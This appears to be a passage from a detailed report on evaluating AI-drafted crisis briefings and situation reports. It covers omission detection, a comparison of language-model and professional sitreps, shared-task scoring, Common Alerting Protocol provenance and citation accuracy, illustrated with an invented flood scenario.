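These results are dated. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are several generations old, and the track ended after 2023 because no experienced team was available to run it. *Crisis2Sum* (Seeberger and Riedhammer, 2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that systems based on language models still tended to fail at long, informative summaries of this data. A current model would very probably do better, but the length limit and the merging rule would also limit its score. The design is more useful today than the numbers. An agency could write its own questions, run several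 current systems on last winter's storms and have its own staff label the results.

### Giving facts different weights

Both years of CrisisFACTS counted every useful fact equally. The formula from 2022 already had a place for a weight on each fact, but the organisers set all the weights to 1 and left other values for later. With weights, recall becomes

weighted recall = total weight of the facts included / total weight of all required facts

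Suppose a list has nine ordinary facts, each with a weight of 1, and the request from Rowan House, with a weight of 10. One briefing leaves out only the request, and another leaves out four of the ordinary facts.

| Facts left out | Plain recall | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|
| The request from Rowan House | 9/10 = 90% | 9/19 ≈ 47% |
| Four ordinary facts | 6/10 = 60% | 15/19 ≈ 79% |

Plain recall favours the briefing that would leave 23 people in a flooding building.

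The weight of 10 for the rescue request is arbitrary, but the second briefing scores higher at any weight above 4. People who disagree about whether a rescue is worth 10 power cuts or 50 may easily agree that it is worth more than 4.

Long lists are a bigger problem. If the list had 99 ordinary facts, a briefing that missed only Rowan House, with its weight of 10, would still have a weighted recall of 99/109, or 91%. Raising the weight to 1,000 would lower that to 9%, but the score would then depend almost entirely on that one fact. It is simpler to report critical omissions separately, as the studies of medical notes did with major and minor errors, and to fail any briefing that has a critical omission.

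#### Who should set the weights

The people who will act on a briefing should have the most say in setting the weights, because the right weights depend on the decision. Nine residents who cannot walk matter more to an ambulance dispatcher than 340 homes without power. A power company would reverse that order, and a donor might care most about how many people will need shelter next week. A single set of weights would not suit all three, so each kind of reader needs a separate list.

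Readers who judge which facts matter can still overlook people they rarely hear from. An emergency office could ask care homes, disability groups and residents of places with poor phone coverage what a briefing must never omit. It should decide how much each fact counts before it sees any system's output. Otherwise, even an honest developer may decide that the facts its system missed were not very important.

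Several people should rate the facts independently, because experts disagree. In Lin and colleagues' study, two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions that one system had found. At least one clinician considered 141 of them clinically meaningful, but both agreed on only 71. If omitting a fact could lead to deaths, the higher rating should probably count, since including an unnecessary line does much less harm than leaving out a rescue.

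Weights also need to change during an event. Alder Bridge mattered little until Alderton Bridge closed and the ambulances had no other way across.

### Methods for finding omissions

CrisisFACTS needed six assessors, who took a few days for each event. Researchers have since tried to find omissions automatically, so that a system could flag them before anyone reads the summary. None of the three methods below has a published test on crisis alerts.

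#### Comparing the summary with everything in the sources

In October 2025, Dejl and colleagues proposed three ways to measure comprehensiveness, their term for the share of relevant source facts that a text includes:

comprehensiveness = covered facts / (covered facts + missing facts)

The entailment version splits the answer and the sources into single statements, discards the irrelevant ones, and has a model compare the rest in pairs. A source statement counts as covered if something in the answer implies it. The question version generates questions and compares only answers to the same question. The end-to-end version puts the user's question, the sources and the answer into one prompt and asks a model to list what the answer covers and what it misses.

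Dejl and colleagues tested the measures on texts that contradict one another, with answers that reflected only some of the texts. They also checked 50 outputs from each measure by hand. The entailment version was completely correct in 48% of cases, the question version in 66% and the end-to-end version in 88%. The end-to-end version was the simplest, and it probably did best because it gave the model each fact in context.

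However, its results varied more with the choice of model, and it sometimes failed to match facts in long texts when the wording differed. The two better versions also gave quite different scores to the same answers. On 500 questions from Reddit, gpt-oss-120b's answers averaged 71% with the question version and 83% with the end-to-end version, so an agency can't meaningfully compare scores from one with scores from the other.

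The entailment version would be impractical for a crisis stream. With *r* statements in the briefing and *c* in the sources, the number of comparisons is

2*rc* + *c*(*c* − 1)

A 40-statement briefing with 12,000 relevant source statements would require about 145 million comparisons. The question version needs far fewer, and its questions could come from the ICS 209 or an agency's own list. The end-to-end version would have to process the stream in batches and then merge the results.

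All three would also need information about time and reliability. Without it, they would list "Alder Bridge is closed" as missing even after the bridge had reopened. Dejl and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not account for source reliability and can penalise an answer for leaving out misinformation. On the Lenn, a briefing could lose marks for correctly leaving out a report of a dam failure.

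#### Changing a fact in the source

COVERAGE-TRACE, the method of Karkehabadi and colleagues, tests one fact at a time. It changes the fact in the source, keeps the summary the same, and measures how much the summary's probability under a language model drops. Changing the number of Rowan House residents in message 5 from 23 to 60 should lower the probability of a briefing that mentions the 23 residents, but should make little difference if the briefing leaves out the care home.

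The measure uses the average log-probability of the summary's tokens, which is higher when the model finds the text more likely:

dependence on the fact = average log-probability with the original source − average log-probability with the changed source

A small result suggests an omission. The method repeats the test with up to three replacement facts and averages the results, so one odd replacement has less influence.

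The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary contained a certain fact and the other left it out or made it vaguer. The researchers measured success with AUROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen summary with the omission a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. COVERAGE-TRACE scored 0.76 to 0.83 with four small open models, while the best method that compared only the texts scored 0.64.

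A language model asked eight times whether the summary omitted anything scored just 0.55. This is weak evidence against LLM judges in general, because the model had 14 billion parameters and its prompt apparently did not specify the fact to look for.

As a control, the researchers applied changes meant for other examples. Performance fell almost to chance, so the method responds to the fact in question. But it also responds to wording. Replacing "simple" with "straightforward" barely changes the meaning, yet it can change the likelihood of a summary that contains "simple". When the researchers adjusted for such effects, AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.62.

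Crisis streams add several difficulties. The method needs the probability of each token in user-supplied text, so it is most practical with open models. The experiments used at most 3,500 characters of source text, or only a few dozen alerts. If several messages contain the same fact, the software has to change it in every message, because any unchanged copy will still support the summary.

Most importantly, someone has to choose which fact to test. COVERAGE-TRACE could test whether a briefing reflects the call from Rowan House, but it cannot identify the call as important. It would work best as a second check on a short list of critical alerts, and for most of those an ordinary search for a name such as "Rowan House" would be quicker and easier to trust.

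#### Learning what professionals include

OmitEHR, a system developed by Lin and colleagues, is meant to learn which facts matter. Clinicians have written summaries of hospital stays for decades, and each one shows what its author chose to keep. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to label 2.9 million sentences of notes from 5,000 stays by whether the clinician's summary reflected them. They then trained a smaller model to predict those labels from the notes alone.

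To check a new summary, the smaller model ranks every sentence in the notes by how likely a clinician is to include it. A language model then compares the top 100 with the summary, and the system lists any the summary does not cover.

The researchers compared this with a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini judged the importance of every sentence. The clinicians reviewed 250 suggestions from each system without knowing which system had made them.

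| | OmitEHR | LLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Omissions per summary that both clinicians confirmed | 2.8 | 0.7 |

OmitEHR was also about six times cheaper, at $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, and took less than 20 seconds, which is fast enough for an hourly briefing.

The result is encouraging, but it measures how many of the system's suggestions were good, not how many omissions it missed. To count those, the clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per stay. The reviewers also saw no suggestions that the researchers knew to be wrong, so the study can't show how readily they would have accepted a bad one. The system checks only 100 sentences, which on average included about half of the sentences reflected in the clinicians' own summaries.

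A crisis version would need thousands of past situation reports, together with the messages their writers had at the time. The reports exist, and McCreadie and Buntain used a collection of 185,956 American incident reports from 1999 to 2020. The messages are much harder to find because the writers got many of their facts from meetings and phone calls that nobody recorded. An emergency office could start collecting both, at least for its own incidents.

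The model would also learn the habits of the people who wrote its training data. Sitreps have described what agencies were doing far more often than what people still lacked, so a model trained on them might rank a list of deliveries above an unmet need. Reports written for donors would be poor training data for a dispatcher's tool. Rare events, such as dam failures, would barely appear in the data, so for those an agency would still need a list that people had written in advance.

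## AI reports compared with reports written by professionals

Kumar's study of October 2026 is the most detailed comparison of AI-written and professional situation reports. It compares 121 professional reports from ReliefWeb with 261 that language models wrote from Twitter posts. The reports cover Cyclone Idai in south-eastern Africa, Hurricanes Irma and Maria, the Puebla earthquake in Mexico and the Kerala floods in India, all of which happened between 2017 and 2019.

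The AI reports could look as complete as the professional ones, but they contained few official figures, mostly because those figures never appeared in the posts.

### How the completeness score works

DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the AI reports, and each report drew on English posts about one day of a disaster. Each model wrote reports with two different prompts, a generic one and one that included the names and definitions of the 15 kinds of information on Kumar's list. The four combinations of model and prompt are called arms.

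An LLM judge then read each report and gave each of the 15 items one of three labels for how well the report covered it. The labels combine into a completeness score between 0 and 1. A report that fully covered 12 items and left out three would score 12/15, or 0.8.

Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the reports on all five disasters. Qwen3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro judged only those on Idai. The professional reports fell well short of 1:

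| Disaster | Professional reports | Average score, Gemini | Average score, Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idai | 56 | 0.821 | 0.845 |
| Irma | 19 | 0.709 | 0.739 |
| Maria | 25 | 0.717 | 0.763 |
| Kerala | 7 | 0.779 | 0.743 |
| Puebla | 14 | 0.500 | 0.567 |

Kumar compares the AI reports with these averages because professionals leave some things out for good reasons. Ten of the 14 Puebla documents were infographics or short snapshots, which have no room for all 15 items. Without them, the Puebla average under Luna rises from 0.567 to 0.725.

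The study calls the professional reports' average score an "empirical human ceiling", a confusing name because some of those reports must score above it. The average is still a sensible benchmark for an agency that wants to know whether AI drafts could match its current reports. But it can't show whether either kind of report is good enough, since human-written sitreps have long neglected what people still lack.

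### A draw on Cyclone Idai

With Gemini as judge, the best AI arm scored 0.827 on Idai and the professional reports scored 0.821, a difference of less than a tenth of one item on a 15-item list. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.049 to 0.059, so the AI reports could plausibly have been worse or better by most of an item. With Luna as judge, the AI reports did not score higher than the professional ones.

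The scoring list gave both the AI reports and the professional reports an advantage. The AI reports that did this well came from the prompt that included the list's 15 items, so the model had been told what its reports would be scored on. DeepSeek V4 Pro had also proposed the categories from which Kumar made the list, so the list may suit the way that model writes. The professional reports had an advantage because the list was based on the same 56 reports that it was then used to score. The reports on Irma and Maria, which were not used to make the list, had lower averages.

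The judges also saw only the first 20,000 characters of each report, and 30 of the 56 professional reports on Idai were longer than that. When Gemini judged 12 of the long reports again in full, their scores rose by an average of 0.056. If the same rise applied to all 30, the professional average would be

0.821 + 0.056 × 30/56 ≈ 0.851

The correction would put the professionals ahead. It is a rough estimate, because only four of the 12 reports were about Idai, but it is about five times as large as the AI reports' lead.

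An average can also hide a serious gap in one item. The AI reports on Idai mentioned displacement much less often than the professional ones, but those on Irma and Maria did not have this problem. An agency that tested a tool on only one hurricane could easily miss a weakness that would matter in the next cyclone.

### The missing official figures

Kumar compared the figures using ordinary software that extracts numbers and looks for exact matches. It treats "2 million" and "2,000,000" as the same number and ignores dates. But it does not match "about 1,000 homes" to 1,007 homes, and it can wrongly match 12 schools to 12 trucks.

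| | Idai | Irma | Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-day official figures that appeared in the AI reports | 11.0% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Official casualty figures that appeared in the AI reports | 33.0% | 52.1% | 12.5% |
| AI reports' figures that matched an official figure | 14.9% | 16.3% | 15.3% |
| Official figures that matched a number in the day's posts | 14.3% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| AI reports' figures that matched a number in the day's posts | 85.4% | 90.1% | 85.8% |

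The AI reports mostly repeated numbers from the posts, as their instructions required, and most of those numbers were not in the official reports. They were not necessarily wrong, since someone may post the correct depth of water in one street, which no official report will mention. But checking the AI reports against the posts would have passed most of their numbers, even though about nine in ten of the official numbers were missing.

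Results were better for casualty figures, probably because news outlets and the public repeat death tolls. The rates for Irma and Maria come from only 8 and 12 pairs of reports, so the large difference between them may be due to chance.

Repeating posts also carries a privacy risk. A spot check found that the AI reports could include phone numbers and email addresses from people's posts, so Kumar did not publish the reports and recommends screening drafts for personal data.

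#### How low the source ceiling was

Even the 14.3% to 19.6% of official figures that matched the posts is misleading, because most of the matches were coincidences. A manual audit of 25 found that only four referred to the same thing. The audit also examined 50 official figures that the software had failed to find, and five of them were in the posts after all, presumably in a different form. Applying both corrections to the result for Idai gives

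0.143 × 4/25 + 0.857 × 5/50 ≈ 0.11

Roughly 11% of the official figures actually appeared in the posts, but the audit was small and the true share could easily be half or double that. Even at double, a perfect model would have missed most of the official figures. The evidence that the models took their numbers from the posts is much stronger, since 24 of the 25 matches between the AI reports and the posts were genuine.

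The ceiling was probably higher for Puebla and Kerala, where 36.2% and 39.0% of official figures matched a number in the posts. Kumar leaves these two out of the main results because each had only eight pairs of reports. Kerala also had the most posts per day, which makes both real and coincidental matches more likely.

The biggest weakness of this measurement is the sample of posts. HumAID contains about 77,000 posts from a collection of about 24 million, or 0.32%. If its creators had chosen them at random, a figure that appeared in 100 of the original posts would have had only a 27% chance of reaching the sample:

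1 − (1 − 0.0032)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.27

A figure that appeared in 1,000 posts would have had a 96% chance of being included. The creators filtered the posts first, so these odds are only illustrative, but a system with access to the whole stream might find many more official figures. Language may also have limited how many figures the models could find, because they read only English posts and Idai did its worst damage in Mozambique, where the official language is Portuguese.

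The result therefore applies to this sample, not to social media in general. It still supports Kumar's advice to connect drafting tools to the channels that official figures come from and to use social media to find new needs and places to check, although the study did not test that arrangement. The framework of Decostanzi and colleagues comes closer to that arrangement because it uses humanitarian documents, so it should be able to include many more official figures.

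### Dates, issuers and authority

Professional reports include their date, issuing organisation, series number and the authority behind them. The AI reports included these details less often in all 12 comparisons, with four judges for Cyclone Idai and two for each of the other disasters.

Some of these details are on the list partly because Kumar told the model that built it to look for them. That was reasonable, since a simple word search of the 56 Idai reports found 395 "as of" dates and 413 phrases that attribute a fact to someone, or about seven of each per report.

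The comparison is partly unfair because the models lack information that professionals have. A day's tweets don't show which office is issuing the report or where the report falls in the series. An agency could quickly fix this by having ordinary software add the date, the office and the report number.

But that fix could make matters worse by giving an unchecked draft the same false authority as the intelligence report on the Chinese ship. Kumar recommends that the issuing office supply these details itself and that nobody circulate the raw draft under an agency's name. Reviewers should focus on the figures, dates and sources, because the headings will nearly always look right.

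### When a better score means a less complete report

On the three main disasters, AI reports with higher BERTScores, which measure closeness in meaning to a reference, tended to be less complete. The correlation was between −0.43 and −0.47, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. When Kumar averaged the scores for each of the four arms, the ranking by BERTScore was the exact reverse of the ranking by completeness on both Idai and Irma. With only four arms, an exact reversal would happen by chance 1 time in 24 for each disaster.

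Length explains part of this. On Idai, longer reports were more complete (a correlation of 0.532) but had lower BERTScores (−0.446). The standard formula for removing the effect of a third factor gives

(−0.43 − 0.532 × (−0.446)) / √((1 − 0.532²) × (1 − 0.446²)) ≈ −0.25

More than half of the relationship therefore remains among reports of similar length.

*MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models on tasks for the German public sector, also found that longer outputs had lower BERTScores, with a correlation of −0.37. Extra words that match nothing in the reference lower the precision part of the score. One model, Mistral Large 3, ranked first for factual correctness but 16th on BERTScore. Extra words may not fully explain the scores of crisis reports, because BERTScore has a 512-token limit and probably compared only the opening of each report. Extra material on later pages would then not affect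 the score.

BERTScore can also miss errors that reverse a conclusion. *MedMeta* (2026) tested models that drew conclusions from medical studies, giving them either the real findings or negated versions. The average scores were 0.835 to 0.855 with the real findings and 0.840 to 0.845 with the negated ones, so a reader could not have identified the false conclusions from the scores alone.

The other measures in Kumar's study didn't reliably track completeness either. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, had no significant relationship with completeness on any of the three disasters. Gemini also rated each report's general quality without seeing the list of 15 items. More complete reports tended to get higher ratings on Idai but lower ones on Irma and Maria, and none of these relationships was significant after correcting for the number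 of tests. The weak agreement on Idai was also partly circular, since it was stronger when the same family of models rated both quality and completeness.

In these results, the scores don't match completeness, but that doesn't prove completeness is the better measure. A longer report usually covers more of any list, yet a dispatcher may be better off with half a page. An agency should be reluctant to choose a tool by its BERTScore, but it should also decide how much information its readers can use before paying for more coverage.

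### Which results depend on the judges

The study's findings do not all rest on the same kind of evidence:

| Finding | Needs an LLM judge and the 15-item list? |
|---|---|
| AI and professional reports were about equally complete on Idai | Yes |
| AI reports gave dates and issuers less often | Yes |
| BERTScore fell as completeness rose | Yes |
| AI reports contained few official figures | No |
| Most official figures were missing from the posts | No |

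To test the judges, Kumar labelled 100 items from the Idai reports without seeing the judges' answers. Gemini agreed with 91% of these labels, Qwen with 86%, Luna with 83% and DeepSeek with 79%. These rates are less impressive than they look, because a judge that always chose the most common label would have agreed with 72%.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement after adjusting for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Gemini scored 0.80 and the other three between 0.59 and 0.68. Luna's kappa was 0.76 on professional reports but only 0.47 on AI reports. Its lower agreement on AI reports weakens the results for the other disasters, where Luna was one of only two judges.

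The judges also disagreed about whether one item was a weak spot. Their scores for it ranged from 0.520 to 0.680, and the study's cut-off was 0.6, so two judges flagged the item and two did not. Qwen's answers were unreadable 159 times, mostly on the item with the largest gap between AI and professional reports.

A more basic problem is that one person wrote the study, approved the list and labelled the sample. No aid worker did any of this independently. The list also left a lot out. The model that proposed the categories read shortened versions of the 12 longest reports, and a limit of 25 candidates left 57% of its suggestions in groups that nobody reviewed. Kumar notes that adding protection (keeping people safe from violence and abuse) and logistics would probably favour the professional reports, while adding search and rescue or hazard forecasts might favour the AI ones.

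The counts of official figures avoid all of these problems, so they are the most useful part of the study despite the limits of the sample of posts and the crude matching. They are weak evidence of how other models would write, because both models came from DeepSeek. But a figure missing from the posts would limit every model equally.

### The LT4CPR shared task

Researchers at the University of Washington and George Mason University ran a competition in writing situation reports in September 2026. The announcement, LT4CPR's *Shared Task on Situation Report Generation* (2026), describes the input as a collection of social media messages about a crisis, with details such as metadata, and the output as a structured or narrative report. The organizers promised teams a report template, a machine-readable format and a sample reference report. The schedule gave teams six days between the release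 of the test data and the deadline.

According to Kumar, under the guidelines at the end of August, sections 3 to 11 of each report were scored on how similar the text was to a reference, how well the individual bullet points matched, and whether the confidence labels agreed. The scores were averaged over repeated outputs for each time window, then over the windows in each crisis, and finally over the crises, so a crisis with many windows does not dominate the result.

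The official ranking used the average of BERTScore and BLEURT, a model trained to predict how people would rate a text's similarity to a reference. The match between bullet points became a secondary measure. The official software did not calculate the agreement between confidence labels, although the task's designers had asked for these labels. A system could therefore label every rumour as certain with little or no effect on its rank.

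As of early December 2026, the teams' scores and papers do not seem to be widely available, so it is hard to say which methods worked.

#### Does the criticism apply?

Kumar argues that the ranking doesn't necessarily reflect how complete the reports are, because BERTScore fell as completeness rose on all three main disasters. This is a good reason for the organisers to check their scores, but it doesn't show that their ranking was wrong, because Kumar did not test BLEURT or use the competition's reference reports.

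Those references may also make BERTScore work better. They cite tweets from the input, while Kumar's references were professional reports whose writers had many other sources, so a system that summarised the tweets well should come much closer to the competition's references. The organisers already check the tweets each reference cites. Kumar wants them to extend this check to the whole input and publish it with the results, which would show how many of the expected facts a system could have found.

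These proposals also include scoring some human-written reports the same way, so that teams know what a good score is, and checking figures separately. Both seem worth adopting, and the organisers have a chance to do so because the project is funded until September 2027 and its plans include yearly workshops and shared tasks.

#### Why the organisers want these reports

The organisers mainly argue that partial automation could make reports more timely and improve their coverage. *Tapping into Social Media in Crisis* (Lewis, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which three of them co-wrote, reviewed 355 papers on language technology and crisis posts. Of the 292 systems in those papers, 202 sorted messages into categories and only 11 wrote summaries. Only two of the 91 papers that built datasets included summaries or timelines, because people have to write these by hand, so a shared dataset with reference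 reports would help.

Tests in English may also tell us little about a tool that has to read Portuguese or Haitian Creole. LT4CPR's *First Workshop on Language Technologies for Crisis Preparedness and Response* points out that the most severe disasters happen where people do not speak English. Yet more than half of the text datasets in the survey were in English only, as was Kumar's.

The organisers often cite the 2010 Haiti earthquake, when responders received more than 5,000 text messages an hour at the peak, over 80% of them in Haitian Creole. Volunteers and software translated, sorted and mapped the messages, and Lewis and colleagues cite an estimate that this saved thousands of lives. The example strongly supports translating and sorting requests for help, but it is weaker support for automatic situation reports, because a rescuer needs the individual message and its location, which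 a summary of the whole disaster will usually leave out.

Lewis and colleagues found only 26 papers on applications for real crises, and it was unclear how many of those applications anyone in crisis response had adopted. They also ask whether researchers are building what responders need or only what researchers think responders need.

Kumar's study doesn't settle the question of timeliness. It compared AI reports with official reports from the same day, so its results didn't reflect the value of having a draft hours earlier or of learning about a need before officials had heard of it. A fairer test of the organisers' case would use only posts from the first few hours of a disaster and count the needs the draft identified before the first official report did. It should also count false alarms, because responders who send ambulances to the wrong valley based on an early draft do more harm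 than if they had waited for a later one.

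## Tracing each statement to its source

Software can add a date and an issuing office to the top of a briefing, details that the AI reports in Kumar's study often lacked. But these details don't show where each statement came from. A duty officer who doubts that Alderton Bridge is open needs the source of that statement.

### What to record for each statement

A provenance record lists where a statement came from and what people or software have done to it since. This is a possible record for the River Lenn briefing's statement about the power cut, with an invented time of observation:

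| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source passage | Message 10: "340 homes without power in Lower Alderton." |
| Issuer | Power company |
| Time of observation | 07:45 |
| Time of issue | 08:00 |
| Later corrections | None by 08:35 |
| Changes | The drafting model added "about" and dropped "in Lower Alderton" |

The last row is useful because anyone sending help needs the place, which the briefing no longer gives.

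The record needs both times because they can be far apart, as with the eight-day-old death count in the Haiti report.

If software merges two alerts, the record should keep both original passages. Otherwise nobody can later tell that the floodwater was at Alder Bridge and the damaged pier was at Alderton Bridge. The pipeline should write the record as it handles each message, because a model asked afterwards for the source of a sentence may give a plausible source instead of the real one.

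### The Common Alerting Protocol

Many official alerts already carry much of this information. The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) is a standard digital format for emergency alerts and public warnings, and sensors can also use it to report events. *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), from the technical standards organisation OASIS, sets out the current fields.

Every CAP alert must have an identifier, a sender and the time the sender issued it. It must also have a message type, such as Alert for new information, Update for a message that replaces an earlier one, or Cancel for a message that withdraws one. A references field identifies the earlier message by its sender, identifier and time. In a simplified form, the two police messages about Alder Bridge might look like this:

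| Field | Message 2 | Message 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | LENN-021 | LENN-034 |
| Sender | Lenn police | Lenn police |
| Sent | 06:05 | 08:20 |
| Message type | Alert | Update |
| References | None | Lenn police, LENN-021, 06:05 |
| Recommended action | Avoid | All clear |
| Expires | 12:00 | 09:20 |
| Area | 100 m around Alder Bridge | 100 m around Alder Bridge |

Software can find the outdated closure with three rules:

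1. Ignore any message whose status is not "Actual", since CAP has separate codes for exercises, tests and drafts.
2. Mark a message as replaced if a later Update or Cancel lists it in its references.
3. Mark a message as expired if its expiry time has passed.

At 08:35, the second rule marks message 2 as replaced. The engineer's closure of Alderton Bridge stays current because no later message refers to it. If a briefing cites message 2 as evidence that a bridge is closed, the software can flag the statement immediately. This check compares only identifiers and times, so it doesn't need a language model and isn't affected by the bridges' similar names. The coordinates in the area field also distinguish the two bridges.

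#### Where the rules can go wrong

A road may still be closed after its closure notice expires. Google's *Event changes or expiration*, a guide for organisations that publish CAP alerts, recommends letting an alert expire rather than sending an all-clear or a cancellation. A briefing should therefore state that the closure notice has expired and that no update has arrived. The expiry time is also optional. If an alert has none, OASIS lets each recipient decide how long the alert stays in effect, so two agencies could treat the same closure differently.

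The references field is also optional in the standard, but Google requires it for every Update or Cancel. If the police had sent message 11 as a new Alert, the software would have two current messages about the same place and would need another rule to choose between them.

An Update can also remove information that is still true. OASIS defines an Update as replacing the earlier message. So if the police close Alder Bridge and a nearby lane in one alert, then reopen only the bridge, the Update has to repeat that the lane is closed. Otherwise the software will drop the lane closure along with the old alert.

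CAP has no dedicated field for when somebody observed the event, although senders can add their own fields. It has a field for certainty, with the codes Observed, Likely (a probability above about 50%), Possible, Unlikely and Unknown. Software could copy that code beside the statement in a briefing, so readers would still see the uncertainty even if the model dropped "possible" from the sentence.

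The biggest limitation is that social media posts, news articles and notes from emergency calls don't arrive in this format. An agency can give each one an identifier when it arrives, but a person will usually have to link a correction to the message it corrects. This work would be useful after a false alarm. OASIS describes officials cancelling a mistaken alert with a message that refers to it, so that systems still delivering the alert can stop. With a source record for every statement, software could also list every briefing that used the alert.

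### Three ways to attach a citation

A model can cite while drafting by adding a message number to each sentence. This takes only one pass, but according to *C²-Cite* (2026), it relies on the model handling the prompt's citation format correctly.

Software can also match a finished draft to its sources. This works with text from any model but needs a second pass. Because the software starts from each sentence and looks for a source that fits, it can attach a convincing citation to a false statement. For "Alderton Bridge has reopened to all traffic", the closest match in wording is message 11, which is about the other bridge.

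The remaining option is to select passages first and have the model write each sentence from the passages assigned to it, so the citation is set before the sentence is written. A model writing from message 9 alone would have little opportunity to include the reopening from message 11.

#### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of a system's citations that are correct. Citation recall is the share of the correct citations that the system gave. To measure them, someone first has to list the correct links between statements and messages.

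Take the five correct statements in the River Lenn briefing:

| Statement | Correct citations | Citations the system gave |
|---|---|---|
| The river is still flooding | 1, 12 | 12 |
| The level is 4.3 metres and rising | 12 | 1, 12 |
| About 340 homes are without power | 10 | 10 |
| A rest centre is open | 7 | 7 |
| Rain should ease from midday | 4 | None |

The first statement needs two messages because message 12 gives the level and message 1 gives the flood warning level. Of the five citations the system gave, four are correct, and there are six correct citations in all:

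citation precision = 4/5 = 80%

citation recall = 4/6 ≈ 67%

These scores can fail to detect a false statement. If the system left the sentence about Alderton Bridge reopening uncited, neither score would fall, because no message supports the claim and so no correct citation would be missing. An agency should also count the statements that no source supports.

#### Which method works best

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods that cite while drafting with four that add or check citations afterwards. All but one used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Two annotators from a university library found invented or out-of-collection citations in 41% of outputs from the methods that cite while drafting and 37% of outputs from the others.

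Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after drafting for high-stakes work, but their evidence for this is shaky. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the best method that cites while drafting scored 94% for citation correctness, an F1 score that combines precision and recall. A score that high requires recall of at least 89%, yet the same method scored 27% on coverage, which they define in almost the same words as recall. Giving the model retrieved sources had a larger effect, raising correctness on FEVER from 27% to 77% for methods that cite while drafting.

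In *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues compared selecting source passages before writing with citing whole documents while writing. Selecting passages first cut the time people took to check a summary of several news articles from 47 seconds to 22. However, the selected passages fully supported only 79.9% of the summary sentences, compared with 89.3% for whole-document citations. For answers to questions, the selected passages fully supported more of the sentences, at 94.4% compared with 87.6%.

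The lower score for summaries is less worrying than it looks. A whole document is more likely than a selected passage to contain the supporting detail, and when a passage supported only part of a sentence, the rest was often in the same source sentence or the one next to it. Showing a little text on each side of the passage would probably fix many of these cases. The time saved would be smaller for crisis alerts, which are often only a sentence long, than for the long reports that aid agencies write.

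### The attribution study for analysts

In *Where did you get that?*, B, Conroy and colleagues (2025) tested how well software can match finished summaries to their sources. Their readers were analysts, who cannot report anything without knowing its source. The team did the work in 2023 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using the CrisisFACTS disaster data, reports on cyber threats, and sets of news articles from 2011.

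They first used human-written news summaries to compare two ways of matching summary sentences to their sources. One used an entailment model, and the other used embeddings to find the closest source sentences. Three analysts judged the matches for 30 summary sentences. They rated the embedding matches as better, and preferred matches with three source sentences to those with one. But they found a contradiction between the source and the summary in 10% of their judgments of embedding matches, compared with none for entailment with one source sentence and 7% with three.

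The researchers then used embeddings to compare two ways of writing summaries. GPT-3.5 either summarised the material freely or paraphrased important sentences that a program called occams had copied out. The table gives the share of judgments in which an annotator found a contradiction.

| Material | Free summary | Extract, then paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| News | 13.3% | 5.6% |
| Cyber threats, judged by analysts | 14.4% | 7.8% |
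| Cyber threats, judged by security experts | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| CrisisFACTS | 8.9% | 8.9% |

Extracting first also increased the number of fully supported sentences for all three kinds of material. But the matched passages fully supported only 58.9% of the sentences from CrisisFACTS, compared with at least 74% of the sentences from the other two.

These differences are less certain than they look. Each percentage appears to cover 90 judgments (three annotators on 30 sentences), so 8.9% is eight judgments. On the crisis material, one annotator marked 11 contradictions, another four and the third none. For the news summaries, finding sources in the extracts was also easier because the software searched only the extracted text, typically about five sentences, and showed three of them. This makes a sentence easier to trace, but it doesn't show that the summary covers what readers need. If occams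 left out Rowan House, the paraphrase would leave it out too, even if everything else were well cited.

The types of error are more useful than the rates. Most of the factual conflicts in the crisis material came from source sentences about a different time, when the facts were different. The two messages about Alder Bridge have this problem, and CAP's references, where they exist, would reveal it. Other matches were meaningless because the software had cut posts off partway through. In the cyber material, the paraphrase changed "likely" to "highly likely", despite an instruction in the prompt not to deviate from the facts. A citation would lead a reader to the original wording, but only a careful reader would notice the added word.

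### RAGTIME and RAG4Reports

Newer systems have done better at citing sources, though by how much depends on who does the scoring. RAGTIME, a 2025 track of the Text Retrieval Conference, asked teams to write English reports from four million news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, describe two main measures:

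sentence support = sentences that every citation fully supports on its own / all sentences

nugget coverage = required facts found in supported sentences / all required facts

A nugget is a fact that a good report should contain. NIST assessors wrote an average of 16 nugget questions per request and judged the short reports, which were limited to 2,000 characters. Llama 3 70B scored the same reports automatically.

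| Run | Support: automatic | Support: human | Coverage: automatic | Coverage: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest human support | 93.4% | 64.3% | 34.7% | 17.8% |
| Organisers' extracts | 77.1% | 55.0% | 49.8% | 22.7% |
| Highest human coverage | 73.2% | 31.2% | 42.6% | 23.2% |

Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks. The automatic scores fit that conclusion, but the human scores do not. Even in the best run, more than a third of the sentences were judged unsupported. The human scoring was strict, though. A sentence that combined two articles counted as unsupported if each article supported only half of it. Because of an error in assigning the work, GPT-5 mini made about a third of the support judgments, and it was also strict.

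Low coverage is the more serious problem for a crisis briefing. The best run covered the equivalent of about four of the 16 required facts in a way that readers could check. The length limit and the strict support rule partly explain this low coverage, but they don't explain why other runs covered far fewer facts.

#### When a system checks its own citations

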